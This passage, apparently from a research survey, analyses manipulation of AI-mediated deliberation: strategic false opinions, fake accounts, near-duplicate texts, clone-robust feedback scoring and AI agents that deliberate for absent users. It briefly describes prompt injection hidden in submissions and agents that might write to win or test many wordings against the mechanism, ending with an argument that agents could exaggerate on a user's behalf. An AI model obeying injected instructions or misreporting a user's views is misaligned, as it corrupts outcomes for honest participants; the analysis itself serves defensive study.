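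Manipulation is harder for participants who don't know what others will report. Conitzer, Walsh and Xia (2011), in *Dominating Manipulations in Voting with Partial Information*, studied false votes that never lead to a worse winner than an honest vote and sometimes lead to a better one. For many common rules, no such vote exists when the voter knows nothing about the other ballots. When she knows them all, a computer can quickly determine whether one exists. When she knows all but a small part of them, finding one is NP-hard for many rules.

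Members of a Habermas Machine group write their first opinions in private, with almost no information about the others. They learn more when they see the first group statement, just before they write their critiques. But the results of Conitzer and colleagues are about ranked ballots. No one has proved the corresponding claim for free text, that without information about the others, no false text is at least as good as the honest one in every case and better in some.

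Participants may also be unsure how the mechanism will use their input. Holliday and Pacuit used computer searches to study voters who know the other ballots but not which of several voting rules will apply, and found that this uncertainty can reduce or even remove the incentive to misreport. A language model creates similar uncertainty, because a participant can't easily predict how it will respond to her wording. But this protection weakens as people learn. A participant with access to the same model could try out many versions of her opinion before submitting one, and Tessler and colleagues expect that some people may learn to manipulate the result after repeated use. Keeping the prompt secret would slow them down but also make outside audits harder.

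Holliday and Pacuit add that whoever chooses the voting rule should commit to it before seeing the votes, to avoid picking the rule that gives a favoured result. Committing to prompts in advance makes sense for the same reason.

### Instructions hidden in submissions

A participant can also submit text meant to instruct the model rather than express an opinion, which security researchers call prompt injection. Fish and colleagues write that their process must be hardened against such input before anyone uses it for high-stakes decisions.

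A discriminative query includes only one participant's text, so an instruction in that text mostly amounts to misstating her own ratings, unless it carries over into the drafts. A generative query combines many people's texts, so one submission could change what the model writes for everyone. If it does, the protection for honest coalitions fails, because the model may no longer return the best statement for them.

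Fish and colleagues propose that participants vote as a final check. If the vote reveals a violation of BJR, the organiser can fall back on a slate that satisfies BJR with respect to the statements people voted on. The process then does no worse than an ordinary vote on those statements, however badly someone has corrupted the model's output.

### Duplicate texts and duplicate people

Honest coalitions are also vulnerable to participants who take part more than once. With 100 participants and five places, a coalition of 20 can claim a place. If one of the 100 opens 24 extra accounts, there are 124 accounts and a coalition needs 25 of them. She can then claim a place alone, while a genuine coalition of 20 loses its claim.

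No voting rule can by itself stop one person from gaining extra influence by casting many ballots. An anonymous rule has to treat 25 identical ballots from one person like 25 from different people, so the organiser needs some way to check identities.

The veto core has a further weakness if D comes from participants' texts, as in the simulations of Chooi and Gölz, because duplicate texts can change D even without extra votes. In the earlier example with five participants and five statements, a replaces b as the only statement in the core once a's share of D passes 40 per cent. Adding two more copies of a is enough to do this, since it raises a's share from 20 to about 43 per cent.

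Fake accounts add both votes and statements. In the earlier example with 100 people and one statement each, the majority of 60 can block every minority statement. If the minority adds 21 fake accounts, it has 61 of the 121 votes and 61 of the 121 statements, and can block every majority statement instead.

The damage has a limit, however. Let s be the fake accounts' share of all accounts, and suppose every account contributes one text. The fakes shrink an honest coalition's share of the participants by a factor of 1 − s, and do the same to the honest texts' share of D. If the winner is in the ε-PVC of the inflated group, its critical epsilon among the honest participants is therefore at most

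(ε + s)/(1 − s).

With ε = 0.1 and 5 per cent fake accounts, the bound is about 0.16. It holds no matter how the fake accounts vote, but again assumes correct answers about the honest participants.

### What clone-proofness covers

The Schulze rule's clone-proofness covers only copies that every participant ranks next to each other. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) defines a version for near-copies. It applies to training language models on human feedback, where people compare pairs of answers and an algorithm scores every answer from these comparisons. The algorithm is robust to approximate clones if, for any tolerance δ, there is a distance such that adding an answer within that distance of an existing one changes no existing answer's score by more than δ. The new answer's score must also be within δ of that existing answer's.

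The standard algorithm fails this condition (Theorem 3.1). It ranks answers by how often they win on average, much like Borda's method, so copies of a weak answer help the answers that beat it. The paper's alternative gives less weight to answers that resemble others. An answer's weight is the share of all possible answers that are closer to it than to any other answer in the data.

For example, suppose the possible answers form a square and the data contains answers at three of its corners. The answer at the corner between the other two has weight 0.25, and the others have 0.375 each. Adding a near-copy of one of the answers with weight 0.375 raises the combined weight of original and copy to 0.42. With equal weights, the combined weight would have risen from a third to a half. The increase is smaller when the copy is closer to the original.

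This algorithm satisfies the new condition if people give similar answers similar scores (Theorem 4.1). In a test with the prompt "Describe Paris", gpt-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and simulated annotators who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-copies of descriptions changed the standard algorithm's highest-scoring topic from romance to art, but barely affected the weighted algorithm. Procaccia and colleagues caution that the test doesn't show how often clones cause problems in practice.

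| What someone adds | Exact clone-proofness | Approximate version |
|---|---|---|
| A copy that everyone ranks next to the original | Covered | Covered if its text is close enough |
| A slightly reworded copy that some people rank apart from the original | Not covered | Covered if its text is close enough |
| The same opinion in very different words | Covered only if everyone ranks it next to the original | Not covered if the texts are far apart |
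| A second account for the same person | Not covered | Not covered |

The approximate version measures distance between texts, for example with embeddings, which can reflect wording more than opinion. A strategic participant could word one opinion in several ways that are far apart by this measure. The definition also limits only the effect of adding a single answer, so the small effects of many copies could add up. Finally, it assumes that the comparisons reflect the true population, which rules out duplicate people.

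Applying similar weights to participants' texts would create another problem. If 60 people independently write nearly the same opinion, a proportional procedure should count their agreement. But the texts alone aren't enough to tell whether they come from 60 people or from one person with 60 accounts.

### Experiments and payments

The experiments on strategic behaviour covered here concern ordinary ballots, not opinions that a model turns into statements. For *Learning to Manipulate under Limited Information* (2024), Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit trained more than 100,000 neural networks to vote strategically under eight voting methods, with 5 to 21 voters and three to six candidates, and varied the information available to the networks. According to *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026), by Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, Borda's method was comparatively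 easy for the networks to manipulate and instant run-off comparatively difficult. This is a drawback of Borda's method, although it tolerates random prediction errors well and came closest to the veto core among the standard rules.

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues designed a test of whether language models can find such manipulations. It consists of 600 small elections, and for each one a program tries every possible ballot to find which false ones would succeed. The paper gives reference values from these calculations but no results for language models.

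Another approach is to pay people for honest reports. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) describes mechanisms that score a participant's text against the truth or other participants' texts. Its own theorem assumes a mechanism in which honesty already earns more than dishonesty by some margin, and concerns how much implementation error is possible before that advantage is lost. Such payments suit factual reports better than political opinions, which no later event can confirm.

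Tessler and colleagues leave open what rational strategic behaviour would look like in AI-mediated deliberation. They call for adversarial testing, ways to detect insincere input, and mechanisms that encourage honesty. Since most of these mechanisms cannot be fully strategyproof, a more realistic goal would be to limit how much a participant can expect to gain from any false text. No one has proved such a limit for either the Habermas Machine or the language-model version of Process 1.

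### Representatives that write for a person

Participants might not write their own submissions. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where AI agents deliberate for absent users. An agent interviews its user, stores what it learns, and later writes opinions, proposes group statements and ranks them. The platform uses the Schulze rule to select the winning statement. At the time of the study, it had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions across 140 deliberations.

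Because the same agents write and rank the statements, an agent might write to win instead of to represent its user. Low and colleagues compared the platform's method with nine others, some of which separated writing from ranking, on ten deliberations. Two language-model judges rated the platform's statements the most representative. This suggests that the conflict of interest did little damage to the statements, but the comparison didn't test whether agents would misreport if told to win.

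Unintended duplication already occurs. Opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users had an average similarity of 0.745, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.649 for opinions based on an interview about the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written without consultation began with the same phrase. If organisers built D from these texts, the model's habits could count as widespread agreement. Only 8 of 91 users had ever revised an opinion their agent wrote.

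The platform also shows why clone-proofness may not apply in a continuing deliberation. When an agent proposes a new statement, the platform places it in the middle of every existing ranking until the other agents reconsider. A copy of a statement that everyone ranks last would therefore start well above the original.

Delegation could also make manipulation easier. Agents on the platform can read all the opinions in a deliberation before proposing a statement, so they have much of the information that a private first round withholds. An agent could then test hundreds of wordings against a copy of the mechanism, which few people would have the patience to do.

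It isn't obvious that a faithful representative should refuse to exaggerate. Low and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Jarrett and others that defines good representation as reaching the collective outcome the person would have reached by taking part herself. By that definition, an agent should probably exaggerate if the person it represents would have done so.
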